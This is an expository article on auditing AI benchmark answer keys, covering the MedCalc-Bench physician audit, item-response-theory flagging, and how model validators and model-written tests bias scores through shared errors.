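Except for the oldest model, Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In the seven studies where the people agreed most, the average alpha was 0.61 among people and between 0.47 and 0.64 for each model paired with the people. In the other seven, it was 0.28 among people and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the models.

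They then set one person aside at a time and compared the models with that person, both on texts where the other two agreed and on texts where those two disagreed. The published agreement rates are also enough to calculate how often the third person agreed when the other two gave the same label.

| Agreement with the person set aside | More reliable studies | Less reliable studies |
|---|---|---|
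| The other two, when they agree (calculated) | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Models, when the other two agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models, when the other two disagree | 0.66 | 0.65 |

When the other two people agree, the models match the third person nearly as often as those two do, but the models do much worse when the two disagree. The models also disagree more with each other on texts that divide people. In the more reliable studies, two randomly chosen models gave different labels 7.5% of the time when all three people agreed and 25% of the time when they did not.

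Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign that the texts or the instructions are ambiguous, and argue that a disagreement with a human label should not automatically count as the model's mistake. To test this, they rewrote one study's instructions with clearer definitions and rules, and had the people and models label the texts again. Agreement among the people rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the people reached 0.54 to 0.64.

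The human results may have improved partly because the three people who relabelled the texts had also written the new rules and had already seen the texts once. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the instructions had been unclear. However, Mistral 7B and another small model did worse with the longer instructions.

A hard question with exactly one right answer can also divide people and models, just as an ambiguous one can. In political texts, there is often no way to tell difficulty from ambiguity, but in question-answer data someone can frequently work out the answer or look it up. The study also provides little evidence about cases where everyone agrees, since people and models could be making the same mistake. Its findings are therefore compatible with the bias that Stolwijk and colleagues suspect. Texts that divide people can account for many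 of a model's apparent errors, while others come from habits that models share.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people review the texts on which models disagree, along with a random sample. Without the random sample, people would never see the errors on which all the models agree.

When some items remain ambiguous after review, one proposal is to report the share of positive items as a range. Counting every ambiguous item as negative gives the lower end, and counting every one as positive gives the upper end. If reviewers of 1,000 questions find 850 clearly valid, 50 clearly invalid and 100 ambiguous, the share of valid questions is between 85% and 95%. This range doesn't include sampling error, and it is too narrow if the reviewers overlook some of the ambiguous questions.

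## Recomputing answers without seeing the model's

When a question has one right answer, a checker who solves it without seeing the reference answer can't be anchored by that answer. Comparing the two answers can also expose a wrong reference answer that looks reasonable to a reader.

When a checker's answer differs from the reference answer, at least one of them is wrong, but not necessarily the reference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and a checker makes independent mistakes on 5% of the items. She disagrees with 95 of the wrong reference answers, but her own mistakes also make her disagree with 45 correct ones. On the other five items with wrong reference answers, she is wrong too, and the two answers differ unless they contain the same mistake. A team that treated the disagreement rate as the error rate would report about 14% instead of 10%, so someone has to review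 the disagreements to determine which answers are wrong.

The most detailed example is an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculation whose reference answers GPT-4 helped to produce.

### How MedCalc-Bench got its reference answers

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covers 55 calculators that doctors commonly use, such as formulas for kidney function and scores for stroke risk. Each item consists of a patient note, a question that asks for one calculator's result, and the reference answer. The dataset has 1,047 test items and 10,053 training items.

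GPT-3.5 searched more than 180,000 public patient notes for cases that suited each calculator. GPT-4 then extracted the values that the calculator needs, such as the patient's age or blood sodium, and a script computed the answer from them. The search produced no usable notes for 21 calculators, so clinicians or simple text templates supplied 20 notes for each. GPT-4 therefore extracted the values for about 627 of the test items.

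Khandekar and colleagues write in the main text that medical professionals verified and corrected the extracted values, but in the appendix that the paper's authors verified them. Both could be true, since several of the authors work at medical schools. Khandekar and colleagues do not report how many values the reviewers corrected or how often two reviewers agreed, and nobody checked the values in the training set.

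The appendix also shows serious extraction errors in one example from the search stage. The model recorded a man's bilirubin, a substance in the blood, as "0.34 centimeters", which was the thickness of his gallbladder wall. It gave his systolic blood pressure as 110, which was his pulse, although the note mentions no blood pressure. This stage was meant to shortlist notes, so these values may never have reached a reference answer.

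Even a perfect check of the extracted values would miss errors in the scripts. The bleeding-score script printed in the paper gives no points to a man with a haemoglobin of exactly 12 g/dL, because that value meets none of its conditions. He would get three points at 11.9 and one at 12.1.

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) compared all 55 scripts with clinical sources and found about 20 errors. One script looked for the misspelled entry "liver_diease", so no patient received points for liver disease. Another had two digits of bilirubin's molecular weight swapped. Some of these errors are debatable, such as the use of an older version of a liver score, and Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone with help from language models. Still, checking 55 scripts takes far less work than recomputing 1,047 answers, and fixing an error in a script corrects every answer it affected.

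### An audit in three phases

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the original release. They used models to find suspicious answers and had physicians review only the worst conflicts.

| Phase | Who checked | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro | The note, the question, the reference answer and how it was computed | 279 of 1,047 answers looked wrong |
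| Recomputation | Five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro | The note and the question | 887 new answers, of which 286 conflicted with the reference answer |
| Physicians' recomputation | Three physicians, one per item | The note and the question | 50 contested items answered |

In the review phase, Gemini could search the web for the correct scoring rules. An answer counted as a likely error only if at least four of the five runs rejected it. One physician then chose seven of these cases from his own field and agreed with the model on all of them. That result is compatible with as few as 65% of the flags being justified, and he did not look at any answers that the model had passed.

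When recomputing answers, Gemini could also run Python code, and it could answer "unknown" if the note lacked something essential. An item got a new answer only if four of five runs matched, or if three matched and a fourth was very close. This produced new answers for 887 items and none for the other 160. Of the new answers, 220 differed from the reference answer by more than 5%, and 66 were "unknown".

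Ye and colleagues then ranked the items by the size of the disagreement, counting every "unknown" as the largest possible disagreement. They drew 50 items from this list and gave each to a physician in a suitable specialty. The physicians could consult reference works or answer that the score was impossible to compute. In most cases they worked out the score from scratch.

The physicians agreed with 10 of the 50 original answers (20%, interval 11% to 33%) and 37 of the new ones (74%, interval 60% to 84%). For whole-number scores below 20, an answer one point away from the physician's counted as agreement. MedCalc-Bench requires an exact match for such scores, so a stricter comparison might lower both figures.

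### Three kinds of error

The examples that Ye and colleagues give show why it helps to recompute the whole answer.

**A wrong value.** One question asks for a patient's albumin-corrected anion gap, which indicates how much unexplained acid is in the blood. The usual formula is

sodium − chloride − bicarbonate + 2.5 × (4 − albumin).

The note does not give the patient's albumin. GPT-4 apparently used his haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, instead, which is an impossible level for albumin. This made the albumin-corrected anion gap 136 − 101 − 5 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75. With a normal albumin of 4, it would have been 30, far above the healthy range. The reference answer therefore missed a dangerous condition, and the right response was that the note lacks the necessary information.

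The Glasgow Coma Scale adds up points for a patient's eye, verbal and movement responses. The script counted one of these values twice, so the score was too high even when GPT-4 had extracted everything correctly.

Another item asks for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, which does not fit the patient, whose glucose was dangerously low at 33 mg/dL. The script still applied the correction and got 141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100) = 139.392. Both values are in the note and the arithmetic is right, so a reviewer who checked only those would have approved the item.

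The review phase flagged answers for 40 of the 55 calculators, but only 34 calculators used values that GPT-4 had extracted. Unless some of the flags were false alarms, at least six calculators had errors that did not come from GPT-4's extraction.

### What the 27% and the 50 items measure

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test answers are probably wrong or impossible to compute, based on 286 conflicts among all 1,047 items. They call this a minimum because the 160 items without a new answer are probably harder than average. The figure would be 32% if those items had conflicts at the same rate as the others, and 43% if all 160 reference answers were wrong.

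However, 27% is not a strict minimum, because the original answer is sometimes the right one in a conflict. If physicians agreed with the original answer in 20% of all 286 conflicts, as they did in their sample, only about 229 answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The review phase had produced a similar total of 26.6%, but it used the same model, and similar totals can come from different sets of items. Ye and colleagues also mention another group that had clinicians review the items, recommended removing 10.3% of them, and treated the rest as valid.

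The physicians rejected 80% of the original answers in the 50-item sample, but those items were on their list only because the two answers conflicted. The 80% figure is therefore not an estimate of the error rate in the whole test set or among the other 761 items. The physicians recomputed none of those 761, and some could contain mistakes that GPT-4 and Gemini both made.

The sample does support the narrower claim that, when the original and new answers clearly conflict, the new one is much more likely to match a physician's. Selecting cases with large disagreements did not favour either answer, since a mistake in either one can cause such a disagreement.

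Ye and colleagues also estimate that the average size of the errors across the whole test set is about 20% or more for the original answers and 9% or less for the new ones. They call the comparison conservative because it assumes that the original answers to all 761 uncontested items are perfect. But it also assumes that the 50 items are typical of the 286 conflicts, when they probably include the largest ones. And it treats the original and new answers to all 761 items as nearly identical, although 160 of those items have no new answer.

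Only one physician worked on each item, and another might have given a different answer. Many notes describe several visits, and the question often does not specify which one to score. Rules also change over time. Under older US guidance, 70 mg of methadone a day was equivalent to 70 × 12 = 840 mg of morphine. Current guidance uses a factor of 4.7, which gives 329 mg, but some states apparently still use the old factor. Having a second physician work on each item would have shown how often such choices affect the answer.

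The five runs came from one model with one set of instructions, so they could all misread a scoring rule in the same way. The runs had largely agreed on all 50 new answers in the sample, but the physicians disagreed with 13 of them.

### Effects on test scores

When a reference answer is wrong, a model can be marked down for a correct response. Ye and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026 on the 887 items with new answers. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and the same responses scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones.

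Part of this difference comes from the 7.4% of the 887 items whose new answer is "unknown". A model that rightly declines to answer them gets no credit under the original key. The new answers also came mostly from a language model, and the tested models may share some of its mistakes. The original key almost certainly understates the tested models' accuracy, but perhaps by less than 16 to 23 points.

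Corrected releases of MedCalc-Bench began to appear in November 2025, so comparing scores requires knowing which release each developer used. In January 2026, Anthropic reported 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without naming the version. When Ye and colleagues ran the model themselves, it scored 62.6% on the original release and 80.5% on a later one. They infer that Anthropic probably used the original. The gap between the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answers, because the later release replaced about 70% of the test items and annotations.

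The corrected versions also contain errors. Krohn-Grimberghe tested models on one of them and audited 58 items that even GPT-5.2 got wrong when given the formulas. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of these errors to the reference answer or the grading and found another 10 too ambiguous to decide. Later work has nevertheless moved to the corrected data. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses a single fixed version of it as the main benchmark.

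### Effects on training

Developers also use such answers to train models. Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching Gemini's new ones.

| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items that physicians answered | 38.4% | 51.9% |
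| 887 items, graded against the new answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies had scored 28% on the physicians' items before training. The 13.5-point gap between them after training is better evidence than the result on the 887 items, because physicians supplied the answers. Gemini produced the answer key for the 887 items, which favors the copy trained on Gemini's answers.

Even so, 13.5 points on 50 items is only about seven items. The published interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points is too narrow to include the uncertainty from such a small sample. It seems to reflect only how much scores varied between saved versions of each copy.

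These are also the items where the choice of answers should matter most. The original key always gives a number or a date, so a model gets no credit for recognising that a question has no answer, and the sample was weighted towards items where the new answer was "unknown". On three other medical test sets, the copy trained on the new answers scored about one point higher. Better answers clearly helped, but the 13.5-point difference applies to the contested items, not to medical questions in general.

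### Choosing which items to audit

An audit can aim to find as many errors as possible or to estimate how many there are. Checking only the suspicious items is good for finding errors but cannot give the overall error rate, which requires checking a random sample or every item.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked every item in selected parts of two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. GPT-4 wrote the pairs in MALLS, and its makers had said humans checked the 1,000 test pairs. Two reviewers with training in logic went through 275 items from FOLIO and the first 100 of the MALLS test pairs. Each reviewed half and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about the correctness of 9.1% of the FOLIO formulas and 7% of the MALLS ones, and settled these cases by discussion.

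Wrong formulas were found in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS pairs. The MALLS figure comes from the first 100 pairs in the test set. If those pairs are typical, the 95% interval for the whole test set is 33% to 52%. The FOLIO rate depends on what counts as an item. Of the 275 items, 73 are stories of about six sentences each, and a story counts as wrong if the formula for any of its sentences is wrong. If each sentence had the same independent chance of having a wrong formula, a chance of about 27% would produce the 42.5% rate.

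The reviewers saw the existing formulas, so anchoring may have led them to miss some errors. They do not seem to have been too strict, though, since they found no wrong formulas among 213 from a third dataset, which instructors had already validated with an automatic tool.

Correcting the formulas raised the scores of three models by 11 to 23 points, much as in the MedCalc-Bench audit. The researchers also corrected the list of logical symbols the models had to use, so some of the gain may have come from clearer input.

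Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, instead checked questions that one question-answering system had answered confidently but got no credit for. Zhang corrected 106 annotations in the original benchmark, which has 1,082 questions about long documents. One reference answer gave the change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods as 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the correct answer is −60.3%. Ten other questions were about a document that the dataset did not contain, because a different PDF had its filename.

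These corrections affect 9.8% of the annotations. Zhang points out that they come from a biased selection, so the overall error rate remains unknown without a random audit. Only 26 of the 106 corrections involved plainly wrong answers to sound questions, while many others involved ambiguous or faulty wording. Zhang also left unchanged about 95 counting and listing questions where a capable system disagreed with the reference answer but nobody could prove the reference wrong.

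Auditing only the answers marked wrong for one system also biases the corrected test towards that system. If the system is right and the reference answer is wrong, auditors can find the error and award the point. If the system makes the same mistake as the reference answer, it gets full credit and nobody checks the item.

### Finding suspects from many models' answers

Using many models reduces dependence on any one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used answers from 114 models to look for wrong reference answers among almost 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together. On a sound question, stronger models should choose the reference answer more often than weaker ones. If they choose it less often, the reference answer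 may be wrong.

For a model of ability θ, the chance of choosing the reference answer is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a match is close to *c* for very weak models and close to *d* for very strong ones.

Land and Bikel fit this curve to each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, and flag the item if *d* = 0 fits better. For example, on a question with two options, where *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, a weak model (θ = −2) matches the reference answer 56% of the time and a strong one (θ = 2) 94% of the time. With *d* = 0, the weak model matches it 44% of the time and the strong one 6%.

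GPT-5.4, rather than human raters, assessed the 200 most suspicious items after weighing the arguments of several strong models. It judged the reference answer wrong in 95% of them, not counting items with no clear best answer. Strong models can share a misconception, and they may all choose the same plausible wrong option on a hard question. Land and Bikel therefore describe the flagged items as a queue for review and do not treat them as corrected.

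Their figures also show that many errors can remain outside such a queue. GPT-5.4 labeled 81% of the 874 flagged items as wrong or having no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. But there were over 18,000 other items, so that 3% is about 550 problems, compared with about 710 in the queue. A team that reviewed only the flagged items would miss more than 40% of these problems.

### Combining targeted and random samples

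Brunello and colleagues tested how much work a targeted review could save. A model judged each formula and rewrote those it considered wrong or doubtful, and a simulated reviewer then checked the items, starting with the most doubtful. FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had seen 20% of the items. Reaching the same accuracy by reviewing the original formulas in random order would have required seeing 76%.

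Most of that improvement came from the model's own rewrites, which nobody had checked. Only 57.5% of the FOLIO formulas were right to begin with, and perfect corrections to 20% of the items could raise this to 77.5% at most, so the model's rewrites must have added at least 12.5 points. For MALLS, where 5% of the items were enough, they must have added at least 27 points. The simulated reviewer also never made a mistake, unlike real reviewers.

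Targeted review can still contribute to a sound estimate of the overall error rate if the team also reviews a random sample of the remaining items and weights each group's error rate by its size. In MedCalc-Bench, 286 of 1,047 items (27.3%) had conflicting answers. Suppose physicians recomputed 100 random items from each group and found 75 wrong reference answers among the items with conflicting answers and 5 among the others. The overall error rate would be 0.273 × 0.75 + 0.727 × 0.05, or about 24%.

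Recomputing even a small sample of the uncontested items would have been informative. If physicians had found no errors in 50 chosen at random, the error rate among all 761 would probably be below 6%, or about 45 items. Checking those 50 would have taken the physicians about as long as the 50 contested items did.

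## What happens when a model decides which items stay

Audits like these leave people with a list of disagreements to settle. It takes less human work to have a model validate the whole test set and delete every item it flags. The developers of a family of Arabic language models did this with a 500-item grammar test, removing 26 items that two commercial models had flagged (*Jais 3*, 2026). For *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of whether models decline questions they can't answer, researchers had a separate model check the generated questions, so that no model judged questions it had written.

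The validator may make the same mistakes as the models being tested. If so, it will delete good items that those models would have got wrong and keep faulty items whose reference answer matches their mistake, and both errors raise the models' scores.

### A study of grammar judgements

Tang and Qu measured this effect in November 2026, but on grammar tests, so their results apply to question answering only by analogy. Each item is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, with one labelled acceptable. In one pair, "James is pleasant to flee from" is labelled acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" is not. A model gets the pair right if it gives the sentence labelled acceptable the higher probability. The analogy is closest for questions where human judgement is the only standard, and weaker where someone can look up the answer.

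The researchers used two datasets that include every human judgement. One has 348 English pairs with 19 to 21 judges each, and the other has 1,693 pairs in Quebec French with 12 judges each. They call a label unsupported if no more than half of the judges chose the favoured sentence. 19 English pairs and 112 French ones had unsupported labels, including the pair about James, on which the judges split evenly.

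Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each validated every pair in two ways. In forced choice, the model picked the more natural sentence, and the researchers flagged the pair if that choice disagreed with the label. In rating, the model scored each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers flagged the pair unless the sentence favoured by the label scored higher. The three models also voted as a panel in forced choice.

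Tang and Qu shuffled each pair's judges 1,000 times to estimate how many human validators a model is equivalent to. The first one, three or five judges acted as the human validators, and the remaining judges supplied the standard for both people and models. The researchers preregistered their measures and decision rules before collecting any validator output, and again before scoring the models under test, so that they could not choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

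### How a validator can agree often and find little

The forced-choice models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the English pairs but found only 9% to 20% of the unsupported labels, while one person found 47%.

The next table converts the published rates into approximate counts to show how both results are possible when unsupported labels are rare. The rates imply an average of about 15 unsupported labels per shuffle, not 19, probably because setting some judges aside breaks ties.

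| Validator | Unsupported labels found | Unsupported labels missed | Supported labels flagged | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 14 | 2 | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 94.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 12 | 10 | 93.7% |
| One person | 7 | 8 | 37 | 86.9% |
| Majority of five people | 7 | 8 | 14 | 93.4% |
| A program that approves every label | 0 | 15 | 0 | 95.7% |

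One person flags about six more unsupported labels than Gemini does, which raises agreement by 1.7 percentage points, but also flags about 35 more supported labels, which lowers it by 10 points. Agreement therefore mostly measures how rarely a validator flags a label. The same weakness lets a program that approves everything pass the Alternative Annotator Test.

The French results are much less stark. The forced-choice models found 38% to 46% of the unsupported labels, close to the 50% that one person found, and a larger share of their flags were justified. In both languages, though, the majority vote of three people had a higher F1 score for finding unsupported labels than any model.

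Rating found more of the unsupported labels, 38% to 52% in English and 68% to 75% in French, but at least four out of five flags were false alarms. Tang and Qu also tried showing the models the label and asking whether most native speakers would agree with it. They write that this never did better than one person, but their table has two cases where it did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.244 compared with 0.239, and 0.321 compared with 0.304.

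### How filtering changes scores

Tang and Qu then tested ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their main filter used Gemini's ratings, which had the highest F1 of any model's on the English pairs, rather than the forced-choice method. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the tested models scored 18.9 points lower on those the filter flagged than on the rest (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). The gap appeared for all ten models and with every other validator.

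In one pair of French sentences, 92% of human judges preferred the sentence with "copinages" to the one with the English loanword "plugs". Six of the seven validators flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred the sentence that most judges chose.

The effect on the score depends on how many such items the filter removes. If a share *m* of the items is harder than the rest by Δ points, deleting them raises the score by *m* × Δ. The filter flagged 341 of the 1,581 supported French pairs (21.6%), and these were 19.1 points harder than the rest, so deleting them raises the score by about 4.1 points. A validator that flags only two good items hardly changes the score, even if both are very hard.

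Across both languages, deleting every pair the filter flagged raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs made no difference. Only part of this rise is a distortion, because deleting unsupported labels should raise scores. On the French pairs, deleting exactly those whose labels people did not support raised average accuracy from 81.9% to 84.4%, while using the model's filter instead raised it to 87.8%. The model's filter deleted a quarter of the French test, mostly good pairs, yet missed 27 of the 112 unsupported labels. On the English pairs, the two filters gave the same average accuracy.

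Rankings of the ten models barely changed, with at most two of the 45 pairs switching order, so the effect would make little difference to someone choosing between them. But the average French error rate fell from 18% to 12%, which would mislead anyone who wanted to know how often the models still fail.

Some of the flagged pairs may be odd enough that anyone would flag them. To test this, Tang and Qu looked at pairs that one person had flagged although most of the other judges supported the label. The tested models scored 13.7 points lower on these, and 21.7 points lower on supported pairs that a majority of three people had flagged. With Gemini's ratings, the gap was 19.5 points, significantly larger than with one person but about the same as with three. A good part of the headline gap would therefore also exist with human validators. The forced-choice models gave gaps of 27.5 to 30.4 points,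 which is better evidence that models share preferences that people don't. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the main result, and they call it exploratory.

### The Dutch replication and the study's weak points

Tang and Qu repeated the test on 756 Dutch pairs, 38 of them with unsupported labels. They fixed the prompts, the filter, the tested models and the criteria for success before collecting any output. Supported pairs that the filter flagged were again harder for all ten models, by 13.4 points on average (interval 5.4 to 21.1). Filtering raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random deletion did.

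Two other findings were weaker in Dutch. The model's filter and a human filter gave the same average accuracy, and only one of the seven validators flagged pairs that were significantly harder than those a single person flagged. The replication confirms that models do badly on the good items that a model would delete, but it gives little support to the idea that a person would delete easier ones.

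The English detection figures are based on only 19 unsupported labels. The preregistered question was whether the best model would be worse than three people at finding unsupported labels. The model's F1 was 0.08 lower, but the interval ran from 0.30 lower to 0.15 higher, which is a "weak pass" under the study's rules. The verdict excludes the French data because random halves of the judges agreed too little with each other.

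An unsupported label may also be correct, since judges may speak different dialects. The validators were prompted to go with their first impression and give no explanation. That suits a grammar test, but a model that validates questions can usually calculate, search or reason at length, and might find more faults that way. The tested models were small by current standards, so the gap could be larger or smaller for the best models.

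### Model validators on question-answer data

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports the closest test on question-answer data. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The researchers checked 5,700 of its questions by hand, estimated that 6.5% of the whole exam is faulty, and asked several models to find the faulty questions. Without reference material, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus found between 20% and 49% of them, depending on the model and the prompt. With paragraphs from Wikipedia in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus found 83%.

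Judging by its published scores, roughly one in six of the questions Claude flagged was faulty, with or without Wikipedia, so finding more faults did not make its flags more reliable. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 questions, of which 65 are faulty. The counts are rough because the published scores seem to be averages across subjects.

| Claude 3 Opus as a filter | Faulty questions deleted | Sound questions deleted | Faulty share of what is left |
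|---|---|---|---|
| Best result without Wikipedia | 32 | about 170 | 4.1% |
| With Wikipedia | 54 | about 255 | 1.6% |

The second filter is good at removing flawed questions, but it also deletes more than a quarter of the sound ones. This may bias the scores, depending on which sound questions it deletes, but the paper did not measure this.

Later results are hard to compare with these. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used the probabilities that models give to each answer option to look for faults in 373 MMLU questions, and found two to four of the nine known faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports 98% precision when OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 school mathematics questions. But about 28 of the roughly 30 faults were in the grading program, which, for example, accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".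 Only about two questions were ambiguous or had a wrong key, and the paper doesn't report how many faults o1 missed.

Some evidence suggests that validators and tested models agree with each other on this kind of data. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro checked human choices between two chatbot replies and judged 191 of the labels in the test set to be wrong. In 142 of these cases, it preferred the reply that people had rejected. Three other models sided against the human label in 73% to 83% of the 191 cases, so deleting these items would raise those models' scores. These figures are consistent with either human error or a preference that the models share and people don't.

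Models also tend to make the same mistake when several are possible. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions about images. When two models both contradicted the answer key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. In some of those cases the models are probably right and the key is wrong, so the true overlap in errors is likely smaller.

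*HeurekaBench* (2026) filters in the opposite direction, discarding multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answered correctly. This makes a test harder, especially for those two models. It can also increase the share of faulty questions, because a wrong answer key is one reason a capable model fails.

### Choosing a different validator

One possible remedy is to use a validator from another developer. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same developer make more similar errors, but so do more accurate models, even when they come from different developers.

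Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much choosing models from different families reduces shared errors. They had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and used two methods to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. With one method, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within a family to 8.9% across families. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4% within a family to 8.9% across families.

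A formula in the paper explains why the change is so small. If the two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a validator that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces that share to 6.3%. A more accurate validator can therefore help more than one from a different model family.

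Adding validators also has limited benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21 provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In the grammar study, the panel of three models found only 11% of the unsupported English labels, and two of its members each found more alone.

### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

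Shared errors also matter when the model writes the items. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and general knowledge, then take their own and one another's. They divided each model's accuracy by the average of all seven, both on these tests and on human-written ones. This ratio was higher on a model's own test than on the human-written test, by 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in general knowledge. A model that is average on the human-written mathematics test would thus score about 10% above average on its own.

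Most of the advantage came from wrong reference answers. A model that makes a mistake when writing the answer key tends to repeat it when tested, and the mistake is marked correct. In mathematics, this effect accounted for 0.09 of the advantage, while topic choice and writing style accounted for about 0.02 each. Having someone else recompute the answers should therefore remove most of the bias.

Grading adds to the problem. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for a translation test, mostly in languages with little training data. When each model also graded the translations, it gave its own the best average rank, 0.26 to 0.55 of a place better than its rank on the other models' tests. When an independent program did the grading, this advantage was 0.09 to 0.24 of a place.

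Both studies show models doing better on their own tests, but there is less evidence that a test favours other models from the writer's family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models gave higher scores to answers from their own families, while Llama and Mistral models did not, but this result concerns grading rather than question writing. The CondaQA questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote may have favoured OpenAI models, because all three scored higher on them than on the human-written version, while two of the four other models scored much lower. However, the sample was small, and on DROP the OpenAI models gained no more than the others.

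A biased test can still be good enough for some decisions. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) used model-written questions to compare systems that search documents before answering. Rankings based on these questions were reliable for search settings but not for answering models. The researchers suspect that the questions' style favoured some models, and that the generated task differed from the human one.

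### Letting people decide about flagged items

Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to human judges instead of deleting them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, did this with samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In reading-comprehension sets, they found problems with up to 30% of the items, largely because the questions were so open-ended that the key could not list every acceptable answer. When people make the decision, a good item flagged by mistake takes some time to read but stays in the test.

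This method still misses faulty items on which every model matches the answer key, so Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as a lower bound. When Truong and colleagues later ranked questions by the response patterns of up to 91 models, an expert found 16 more invalid questions in one of the same benchmarks, though some may have been grading faults that the earlier team did not look for. Response patterns can't be used to check every item either. Land and Bikel had to leave 1,685 items out of their analysis because every chatbot-style model gave the same answer.

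Scores usually also rise after a careful human review. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), experts used model cross-checks to help repair 1,143 items from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, and eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version. A rise alone therefore doesn't show that a filter is biased.

A team can test for bias by having people judge a random sample of the items the model flags for deletion. It then compares the tested models' accuracy on the flagged items that people approve with their accuracy on approved items that the model kept. If accuracy is much lower on the approved flagged items, deleting the flagged items would hide real failures. With 100 approved items in the flagged group, the margin of error is about nine points, which is small enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the grammar study.
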